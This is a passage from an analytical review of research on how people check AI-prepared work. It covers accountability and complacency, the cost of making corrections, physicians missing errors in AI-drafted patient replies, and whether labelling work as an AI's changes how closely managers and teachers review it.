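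Feeling accountable mattered most when the task seemed complex and the workload was high. In that case, each one-point drop in felt accountability went with a 0.37-point rise in complacency (95% interval 0.15 to 0.59). The rise was 0.12 points with high complexity alone, 0.001 with high workload alone, and 0.14 with neither, and all three intervals included zero. For a clinic, this would suggest that making a coordinator answer for his checks helps mainly on a hectic day with complicated bookings.

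The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. The combined effect (0.12, standard error 0.06) only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The numbers also fit closely if "high complexity" means people who *rated* the task about one standard deviation more complex than average, rather than people who read the longer procedure. If so, the result partly compares people who found the task hard with people who found it easy.

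Workload by itself had almost no effect on complacency (0.003 of a point, standard error 0.15). Le and Kunz's participants read that they were busy but had nothing else to do while they reviewed the refund report, so their attention wasn't divided. The volunteers in the 1993 flight simulator study had other jobs to do at the same time, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Answering for results or for procedures

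In the warranty experiment, the diagnostic report on a faulty television pointed to a possible defect in its power unit, which the warranty would cover. The AI's letter attributed the fault to the customer's home power supply. Half of the participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedures for reviewing claims, whatever the result. The other half read that it would judge them on results, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests.

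Le and Kunz report a questionnaire score for how far participants tended to trust wrong AI output, but not how many participants used the letter. When participants were accountable for following procedures, each additional point of complacency was associated with a score 0.43 points higher (95% interval 0.12 to 0.74). When they were accountable for results, the estimate was −0.09 and its interval included zero (−0.39 to 0.21). Le and Kunz suggest that people accountable for procedures can complete every required step and feel diligent without noticing that the letter is wrong.

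Kunz and Le advise organisations to hold employees accountable for outcomes and write that doing so tends to reduce the risk of errors. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. Accountability for results weakened the link between complacency and trust in wrong output, but it did not clearly lower that trust. At an average level of complacency, people who answered for results scored 0.20 higher on trusting wrong output than people who answered for procedures, though the difference was well within the margin of error (standard error 0.26).

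The outcome message also gave participants a separate reason to dislike the letter. A letter blaming the customer's own wiring is unlikely to satisfy him, so participants judged on customer satisfaction might hesitate to send it even if they hadn't noticed that it conflicted with the diagnostic report. Testing an error that pleases the customer, such as an overgenerous refund, would show whether accountability for results helps people find mistakes or just makes them favour the customer.

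Earlier research mostly suggests the opposite. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they expect to explain how they reached a decision, not just answer for how it turned out. Le and Kunz draw on that review for their theory. The findings may differ because "procedure" can mean very different things. If the warranty procedure had required staff to compare the letter with the diagnostic report line by line, staff who had to answer for the procedure would have had to answer for the check that reveals the error.

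### Feeling accountable and being held accountable

In all six experiments, Le and Kunz assigned participants to read either a high-accountability or a low-accountability message. They compared the two groups to confirm that the messages had changed how accountable people felt. But their analyses of complacency, willingness and acceptance use participants' own ratings of their accountability, reversed so that higher numbers mean less accountability.

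The difference matters because when chance decides who reads which message, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their behaviour must come from the message. People's ratings of how accountable they feel aren't assigned by chance. A conscientious person may feel accountable whatever the message says and also check more carefully, in which case the ratings would be correlated with checking even if accountability had no effect on it.

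The problem is more serious in some experiments than in others. In the clinic experiment, the message accounted for about 40% of the variation in how accountable people felt. In the clothing-shop experiment it accounted for about 4%, because even the low-accountability group rated its accountability at 5.63, compared with 6.07 in the high group. Nearly all of that experiment's evidence therefore comes from differences between people who had read the same message. Comparing the two groups' complacency scores and acceptance rates directly would avoid the problem, but Le and Kunz don't report that comparison for any of the six experiments.

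The second link, from complacency to accepting errors, has the same problem because Le and Kunz measured complacency and did not assign it. Participants who found the task boring might report more complacency and accept more errors without either causing the other. Le and Kunz nonetheless describe the experiments in their limitations section as a "causally identified test" of how insufficient accountability drives complacency. That description would fit a comparison of the assigned groups better than the analysis they published.

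Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. A researcher who had looked only at the pilots' feelings would have concluded that holding pilots accountable works, and a manager who acted on that conclusion might have seen no improvement.

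*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes research on pilots and a parallel experiment with students, which found the same relationship between feeling accountable for how one uses an automated aid and verifying what it does. The 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gives better evidence that experimenters can produce such an effect, because making students answerable for their performance or accuracy reduced their errors. Perhaps professional pilots already feel as accountable as any instruction could make them, while students have more room to change. If so, accountability messages would help most in jobs where nobody has yet made clear who is responsible for checking.

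The content of the message may also affect how carefully people check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some received only general information. Those who read about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

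In Skitka's experiment with pairs, telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce as students with ordinary training did.

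Neither experiment quite tested what Le and Kunz have in mind, because reading that a decision is yours is a weaker form of accountability than expecting a manager to ask you to explain it. Still, both experiments recorded what people did, and in both, knowing what might go wrong helped people more than being reminded that they were responsible. For the clinic, this suggests telling the coordinator that the assistant sometimes drops requests, as well as that he is responsible for the schedule.

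The accountability message in Le and Kunz's experiments is also hard to interpret because it combined a duty to justify one's decisions with a more thorough check and a manager's review. The review could make the coordinator more careful, because he wants to impress the manager, or less careful, because the manager might catch whatever he misses. Clinics that can't review every schedule a second time would want to know whether the duty to justify decisions works without the manager's review.

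The low-accountability message also told people that a basic check was enough. Anyone who then checks less is partly following instructions, so it is hard to call them complacent.

### Would people behave this way at work?

Participants played roles, read a short scenario and risked nothing if they approved a mistake. Le and Kunz acknowledge that role-playing can't fully reproduce how professionals behave, but they respond that participants found the scenarios realistic and believable (both ratings averaged between about 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale) and that the link between felt accountability and complacency appeared in all six tasks. That consistency makes a fluke unlikely, but the six experiments share the same weaknesses. If conscientious people tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully, that would produce the same link in all six.

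Their main reply is the customer feedback experiment, for which they recruited 160 retail workers. About 30% worked in grocery and food and 21% in clothing, and more than a quarter had over ten years' experience in the industry. The participants compiled a report on reviews of a fictional clothing brand, Ecowear. How accountable participants felt was again related to their complacency, and their complacency to whether they accepted the error. Years of experience made no difference to either.

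This answers the objection that only people unfamiliar with retail would behave this way. It doesn't show what the same people do in their own shops, where they know the products, could face consequences for a wrong report, and might really be asked by a manager how it happened. A grocery worker also may not be used to summarising clothing reviews. The experiment tested only the basic chain, so the findings about teamwork, workload and accountability for results still come from participants whom Le and Kunz did not select for their occupation.

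A pilot with physicians suggests that people may check AI output more carefully when they bear real responsibility for it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content on average, but the review took about as long as their usual manual work because they felt professionally bound to verify everything. Three physicians are a very small sample, and they may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching. Le and Kunz call for experiments with partner firms to observe how employees check AI output on the job.

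## Do people flag and fix errors in AI-prepared documents and messages?

A coordinator who flags a mistake in a schedule then has to fix it, so he has a reason to approve the schedule and move on even if he has noticed the mistake. Le and Kunz's participants accepted or rejected the AI's work without having to repair it, so we can't tell from their decisions how much the extra work affects what people approve.

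In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers varied how much work participants had to do after rejecting a figure.

### Checking figures against a table

The participants, paid workers on the online platform Prolific, each saw ten tables. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which they marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 emissions come directly from a company, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its value chain.) The researchers, not an AI, had chosen the figures, and they modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

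Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the rest only had to mark it. For half, the AI's first three figures were all correct, and for the rest they were all wrong. Half were told before they started that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 everyone received. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, which came with four wrong figures and three correct ones.

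How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. In the 2025 preprint of the article, Beck and colleagues report that participants caught 82% of figures with a slip such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for a valid value, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Beck and colleagues chart the overall catch and false alarm rates without stating the numbers, but they can be roughly estimated. If the last seven tables contained one wrong digit, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, people caught about two-thirds of the errors. They judged about 67% of all seven figures correctly, so they must also have flagged the three correct figures about a third of the time. Most of those false alarms probably came from the BlackBerry table, which 79% of participants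 got wrong. The AI's figure was right, but participants had to know about two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see this. On the other two correct figures, the false alarm rate would have been about 10%.

Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so haste doesn't seem to explain most of the mistakes. When the analysis adjusted for other differences between people, slower participants did catch more errors but also raised more false alarms.

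### Does having to supply a correction make people flag less?

Participants who had to type in the right value flagged fewer figures and let more wrong ones through than those who only had to mark errors. Beck and colleagues call this tendency weak, but present it in their abstract as one of two main findings. The participants who typed in corrections also raised fewer false alarms, and overall they were right slightly more often (68% against 66%). When the researchers allowed for participants' backgrounds, attitudes and time on the task, accuracy was the same in both groups.

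The extra work probably did more than make people reluctant to flag anything, which signal detection theory would call a shift in the criterion. Reluctance alone would probably have lowered their accuracy, because with four wrong figures and only three correct ones, they would have missed more errors than they avoided false alarms. For accuracy to stay the same, the false alarm rate had to fall by about four percentage points for every three that the catch rate fell. The flags that people gave up were therefore disproportionately mistaken ones.

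Perhaps looking for the right value works as a second check. Someone who suspects that 533 is wrong and has to enter a better figure goes back to the table and may discover that 533 was right, which they would never find out if they only had to click "incorrect". Requiring a correction could therefore stop a hasty participant from reporting a false error, but it could also discourage a tired one from reporting a real error. Where a missed error does far more damage than a needless flag, the requirement would then do more harm than good, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

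Beck and colleagues suggest that employers who want to avoid the effect have one group judge whether figures are correct and another correct those that the first group flags. That would remove the first group's reason to leave errors unflagged, but it might also bring back the false alarms, which the second group would have to sort out. The experiment didn't test this arrangement. It also doesn't show how well people repair what they flag, because all four of its performance measures concern flagging and none records whether the typed correction was right.

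### Early errors, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Early errors made no meaningful difference to later checking. People whose first three figures were all wrong did about as well on the next seven as people whose first three were all correct. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three tables couldn't change, or may have judged each figure on its own.

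It's also possible that many participants didn't realise how inaccurate the AI's first figures were. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each table, so a participant who accepted a wrong figure had no reason to trust the AI less. Telling people that the first three figures were wrong would better test whether early errors make them more careful.

The bonus didn't improve accuracy either. It was small, and only one in ten participants would get it. Many may also have been trying their best already, and a bonus couldn't help participants who didn't know how to count Scope 2 emissions.

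Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This fits Le and Kunz's result with the feedback report, where people readier to use AI were more likely to accept the error.

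But the sceptics also flagged more of the correct figures. That habit would have improved their accuracy here, because most of the scored figures were wrong, but it could make a sceptic less accurate in an office where the assistant is usually right. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers rather than only sceptics, and they warn that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate such systems.

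### Physicians replying to patients

The people checking emissions figures had no expertise in the subject and only a small bonus at stake. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that they could edit before sending.

Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

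In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, only one of 20 physicians caught and corrected all four errors in AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and on average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits.

So for each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited the reply, perhaps to make it friendlier or shorter, but left the error in.

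The effort of making a correction can't easily explain most of these misses. Correcting the name of a medicine takes seconds, and telling a parent that a child needs emergency care takes one sentence. Even in a simulation, a physician who had recognised diabetic ketoacidosis is unlikely to have left that sentence out to save effort. Only five of the 20 caught it, and most of the others probably never noticed it.

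The draft may have made the diagnosis easier to miss. A physician who reads the parent's message with no draft has to work out what is wrong with the child. With a draft, she can instead check whether it is a reasonable reply about a stomach bug, and it may well be. But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the diagnosis without one.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed that the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one draft with an error, at least 14 of those who believed the drafts were safe had sent a faulty one.

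Physicians at work can also ignore a draft and write their own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three trials in working clinics where clinicians initially used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one trial, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Fewer errors may reach patients in practice than the simulation suggests, because some of the physicians who sent a faulty draft might have discarded it at work.

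Discarding a draft also avoids the work of fixing it, which can be considerable. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts created extra editing for physicians. Longer documents take even more work to fix. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

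If clinicians discard the drafts that look bad, the remaining errors may be hard to see. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the unused drafts. Obvious faults, such as another patient's data, were less common in the used drafts, but some subtle omissions, such as failing to say that a patient needed more urgent care, were slightly more common.

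The first difference is large, but the evidence on omissions is weak. The drafts clinicians used contained only 36 errors, so a difference of about one percentage point could reflect just one or two errors. An AI checker also assigned the labels, which exactly matched a physician's on only half of 100 test messages. Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts, and clinicians may have corrected some of them before replying.

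### Regrading everything instead of choosing what to check

The physicians had 18 messages, few enough to read each one properly. A reviewer with a much larger pile has to decide what is most worth checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops to study how people approach such a pile. The participants were 12 computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had graded students' work.

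The participants worked in four groups of three and oversaw an AI system that had already graded students' answers. Each received two exercises with 41 answers apiece and a sample solution for each exercise. They had 20 minutes to check whether the AI had awarded the right number of points, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. All four groups later said this was inefficient and they couldn't have finished that way. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but said the familiar layout of the answers brought back "old habits of grading exams".

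The participants checked conscientiously, which is almost the opposite of complacency, but they didn't choose which answers to check. A grader who works through the pile in order might regrade the first 30 answers very well and never reach the other 52, even if the worst mistakes are there. He would also save the university no time on the answers he regraded.

Afterwards, participants proposed several ways to choose answers. Some would look at unusual answers and those with zero or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse on them. Others would look for students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points. Some suggested the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade.

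Each of these rules would leave some errors unchecked. Someone who reviews only students who failed will never find one who passed by mistake. Participants also had no evidence that the AI was worse at extreme cases, since they knew almost nothing about its record. They asked for that kind of information, such as how confident the AI was in each grade. A coordinator with 80 schedules would also need to know, for example, that the assistant tends to drop requests for breaks, so that he could decide which schedules to check closely.

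The workshops also suggest that correcting errors can be unpleasant as well as laborious. One participant, who looked for points that students didn't deserve, felt bad about taking them away, because the students would have kept them if nobody had intervened. Another participant in the same group, who tried to keep AI errors from causing students to fail, enjoyed the task more. Reviewers may therefore be more willing to fix errors that hurt the person being assessed than errors that help them.

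Faas and colleagues ran the workshops to collect ideas for interfaces and don't report how many grading errors participants found. Regrading a third of the answers properly might catch more errors than skimming all of them. The participants were new to the task, and all four groups questioned their first approach within a single session, so people who oversaw grading regularly might soon stop regrading everything.

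One idea from the workshops was to give reviewers a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so that they wouldn't feel obliged to decide on every answer and end up regrading the whole pile. But then the university's records would look the same for an answer someone had checked and an answer nobody had opened.

### How to tell an unnoticed error from an unrepaired one

Beck and colleagues' participants may have noticed fewer errors when they had to type in corrections, or they may have noticed just as many and flagged fewer. The experiment can't show which, because flags were the only evidence that someone had noticed an error.

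Survey researchers have met the same problem. People who learn that answering "yes" leads to more questions start to answer "no". In a 2011 experiment, Frauke Kreuter, who also co-wrote *Bias in the Loop*, and her colleagues asked some people the follow-up questions immediately after each "yes" and others only after all the initial questions. The second group said "yes" more often, so the first group had evidently withheld some "yes" answers.

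An experimenter could use this design with the emissions tables. One group would flag errors in all the tables before learning that they also had to supply the right values. Another group would have to supply each value as soon as they flagged an error. If the first group flagged more errors, the prospect of entering corrections would have to be the reason. But the experimenter still couldn't be sure that the second group had noticed the errors they didn't flag, because people who expect errors to mean extra work may also avoid looking for them.

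Telling whether people overlooked an error or noticed it and left it requires a record of where they looked. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment that kept such a record, though its reviewers were AI models. They checked AI-written drafts by looking up lines in the source data, and a server counted the lookups. They caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which covered every line. In a related test, in all 20 reviews where the model looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, it fixed the figure, so the failures came entirely from not looking. People get tired and bored, so they might well leave some of the errors they find, but the same kind of record would show it.

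The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had recognised only four of the 43 bugs they left unresolved. Their main problem, too, seems to have been noticing bugs rather than fixing them, although it would be hard to count those who noticed a bug and didn't mention it.

How much repair work a reviewer does also depends on whether someone else can do it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a laboratory team of one person and several AI agents, and records separately who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. In three experiments, the person caught another team member's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrections, but made only one fix. The agents did nearly all the repairs, and in about a third or more of the corrections a clarification was enough. The record covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate the share of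 errors caught. Still, it shows that a person can help with oversight while doing almost none of the repair work.

An experimenter could also require participants to enter the value they believe is right, and its row and column, for every table, so that agreeing with the AI takes as much work as correcting it. Any errors participants still missed would then be hard to attribute to the effort of making corrections.

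People also keep quiet for reasons other than effort. In an experiment that the software company Atlassian describes in *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, reviewers were less likely to flag planted flaws in a proposal, and less willing to give feedback, when AI had polished it. A coordinator might likewise notice a missing break and say nothing because the schedule looks finished. A button that returns the schedule to the assistant with a one-line note might then be enough to make him speak up, but he would have no reason to press it if he hadn't noticed the missing break.

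## Does it matter whether the work is labelled as an AI's?

The coordinator knows that an AI assistant made the clinic's schedule. If he believed a colleague had made it, he might check it more closely, or less. Researchers can't test this by comparing reviews of real AI work with reviews of real human work, because the two differ in style, quality and kinds of mistakes. In Atlassian's experiment, for example, AI had polished the proposal, so reviewers may have been responding to the smoother text and not to the idea that an AI was involved.

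Two experiments from 2026 isolated the effect of the label on professionals. Each gave all participants the same work, with the same planted errors, and randomly varied who they were told had produced it.

### A tool, an AI employee or a human employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions (for those in human resources) or budgets (for those in finance).

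One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. ALEX-3 and Alex had both supposedly joined the manager's team as direct reports six months earlier, and both appeared on the department's organisation chart.

On average, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who read about the AI tool caught about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups were within half a percentage point of that. The margin of error was about four points, so a large average effect is unlikely. Some managers may have missed the label, though. Only 76% of the AI tool group could later correctly say who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of the ALEX-3 group.

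Of those surveyed, 23% said their companies already list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. The results looked different for these managers. The table shows how the ALEX-3 label changed the results compared with the AI tool label.

| | All managers: AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 | AI agents on the chart: AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 48 | about 0 | 44 | −7 |
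| Errors caught | 41% | about 0 | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

When Wiles and colleagues write that error catching fell by 16%, they mean the seven-point drop in F1 from 44. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that point to real errors:

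F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

The catch rate fell by about seven points, so needless flags alone don't explain the lower F1. Precision fell by a similar amount, from about 70%, although that estimate is less certain. If these managers had only become more reluctant to flag anything, precision would probably have risen, so they seem to have read less closely.

Wiles and colleagues marked the March draft with these results as preliminary. A July version with a new subtitle reports the same 16% drop in the same subgroup, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

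### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

The published averages imply that only about 60 managers in the subgroup read about ALEX-3 and about as many about the AI tool. In groups that small, a few unusually careful or careless people can move the result by several points.

A fair test is whether the label affected these managers differently from the rest. The difference was 8 points for accuracy (95% interval about 1 to 16) and 25 points for requests for further review (about 8 to 42). The intervals for responsibility included zero. The evidence is therefore strongest for the increase in requests and weakest for the shift in responsibility, which is supposed to explain the changes in both accuracy and requests.

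The sizes of the effects also depend on which groups are compared. The main analysis estimates how managers at these companies would have behaved with an AI tool partly from those who read about the human employee. Comparing the ALEX-3 and AI tool groups directly would give a drop of roughly 5 points in accuracy and a rise of about 19 in requests, judging by the published averages and ignoring differences in how well the managers reviewed beforehand. Wiles and colleagues got the same key estimates when they reran the analysis with the human employee as the reference, but this isn't independent confirmation, because changing the reference group in this kind of analysis can't change those estimates.

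It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data, because someone who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a significant result. According to the experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the researchers planned to balance the groups by field, by how often people review others' work and by daily AI use. The registration doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the subgroup was planned.

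Wiles and colleagues do have a sensible reason for expecting a difference. Someone whose company has no AI employees may treat "ALEX-3, your AI employee" as a gimmick, while someone who works with one may take it seriously. They also checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size could explain the pattern, and none of these reproduced it. (In companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the ALEX-3 label did move about 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI, but it had no clear effect on accuracy or requests for review.)

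But companies weren't randomly assigned to put AI on the chart, and the managers at those that did differ in other ways. They were less senior on average, and more of them had bosses who encouraged AI use. They were about twice as likely to say that their company presents AI as a teammate, but also about twice as likely to say that it discourages people from using AI. Some of them may be in this subgroup because they rushed through the survey and tended to tick "yes".

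Companies can't learn much from a result based on 60 people about whether to give an assistant a name, but those that already have an AI employee have reason to test how well their managers check its work.

### How the result grew in the retelling

In the Fortune article *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that people who believed an AI employee had produced the document found fewer errors. The article doesn't mention the subgroup or that there was no average effect. It also reports that people in the AI employee group worried more about their jobs and had less trust. In the March draft, however, those feelings were associated in the survey with how a company's leaders talk about AI, and the label in the experiment didn't change how worried managers were about their jobs.

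The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where several of the researchers work, dropped the qualifier before journalists did. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of their Harvard Business Review article, says that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18% fewer errors. More than 1,200 managers took the survey, but the drop in errors comes from the much smaller subgroup. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also omit the subgroup from their own institute's summary.

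Other accounts are more careful. Krass explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the overall differences were not significant and that the effect appeared only where companies already had AI employees. HCAMag also includes this qualifier, but adds that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. In the full sample, managers caught the same share of errors in Alex's work as in the AI tool's.

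### Did managers ask for a second review instead of checking?

Rogelberg reports that Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests for review as "passing the buck". If Kropp is right, staff are escalating work instead of checking it, and a company that sees many escalations might wrongly conclude that its staff are careful.

The way the experiment measured escalation makes this hard to tell. After the review, Wiles and colleagues first asked managers whether they wanted someone else to look at the documents too. Saying yes carried no penalty, and about 97% of the AI tool group did. The researchers then asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The 22-point increase comes from this second question.

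Under those rules, managers benefit from requesting a review only if they have done badly. Managers in the subgroup who read about ALEX-3 caught only about 30% of the errors, so most of them would have benefited. Their requests also matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often than those of managers who read about the AI tool. Perhaps they knew they had checked poorly and admitted it, which is what one would want from someone who has run out of time.

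Managers also answered both questions after their 20 minutes were up. A manager may have skimmed the documents because he assumed a colleague would see them next, but the experiment doesn't show this. To test it, an experimenter could tell half of the managers before they start that they can request a second review, and tell the other half only when they finish. If the first half caught fewer errors, they would be relying on a second review in place of some of their own checking.

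### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each regrade one student exercise in their own subject. Each exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient.

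Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the mark the work deserved. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

The label mattered when the suggested mark was too harsh. The average gap was 1.38 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labelled as the AI's, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for teachers' subject, region and background, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%.

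When the mark was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference. The adjusted interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, though, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The separate estimates don't establish that the label's effect differs between harsh and lenient marks, but Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analysed all the teachers together.

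Monash University's press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* opens with the overly broad claim that people are less likely to correct mistakes they attribute to AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports both results correctly.

The label's effect was also small compared with the error that teachers left in place under either label. With the whole answer marked up in front of them, they left about half the original error in the harsh case and nearly two-thirds in the lenient one. Some of this may be a matter of judgement. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account, so a teacher who gives a 4 to work worth a 2 hasn't necessarily missed anything. The average remaining error also can't show whether more teachers left the AI's 5 alone or teachers generally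 changed it less.

The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. This would fit Le and Kunz's finding that participants who were more ready to use AI accepted more errors. However, Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the groups' estimates overlap, so the same caution applies here as with the managers.

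### Why the two experiments might differ

Managers caught the same share of errors on average whatever the label, while teachers corrected a harsh mark less when it was labelled as an AI's. The difference between the tasks may explain much of this. Managers had to find errors in unfamiliar documents and faced no penalty for flagging them. Teachers had the right answer in a checklist and had to decide how far to overrule someone else. A label could easily affect that decision without affecting how well people search for errors.

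The experiments also differed in the human's rank relative to the person checking the work. Alex worked for the manager, who was supposed to check his work, whereas the teachers' human grader was a colleague. Neither experiment tested whether people would check a subordinate's work differently from a colleague's.

### Deference, responsibility or expectations?

A general habit of overrelying on AI doesn't explain these results well. If people had such a habit, managers would have caught fewer errors in the AI tool's work than in Alex's, but they didn't. Teachers would have deferred to lenient AI marks as well as harsh ones, and there is no clear sign that they did.

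People's opinions of AI don't suggest that they defer to it either, though someone can distrust AI and still fail to correct it. Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes another experiment, in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% when the employee had.

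Goulas and colleagues nonetheless conclude that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as able. They suggest that harshness itself may look like a sign of competence, as the psychologist Teresa Amabile found with harsh book reviewers in 1983. By their estimate, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. (These come from separate calculations, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

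But they also report that teachers rated the AI as *less* able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. If so, the AI's perceived ability can't explain the extra deference in the way they suggest. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and someone who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to decide the grader was competent.

The second explanation is that people feel less responsible for an AI's work. One manager told Wiles and colleagues about an agent called Kevin. When it errs, colleagues ask why Kevin made a mistake, according to Krass, whereas nobody asks that about a spreadsheet. This explanation fits the subgroup's results, but the evidence that responsibility shifts is weak. Managers divided up the responsibility only after their review, so those who knew they had done badly may have been looking for someone else to blame. Feeling less responsible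 also doesn't easily explain why teachers would leave harsh marks alone but not lenient ones.

People may also expect an AI to make different mistakes than a person would. A teacher might put a colleague's harsh marking down to tiredness or a bad mood, but assume that a harsh AI had applied some rule she didn't know about. That would explain why the direction of the error mattered, but nobody asked the teachers what they expected.

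Expectations could explain the managers' results as well. They had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, so ALEX-3 may have seemed more proven. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. Managers at companies that actually have such agents may also have seen them do good work. The managers could therefore have checked less because they expected fewer errors, even if they felt just as responsible.

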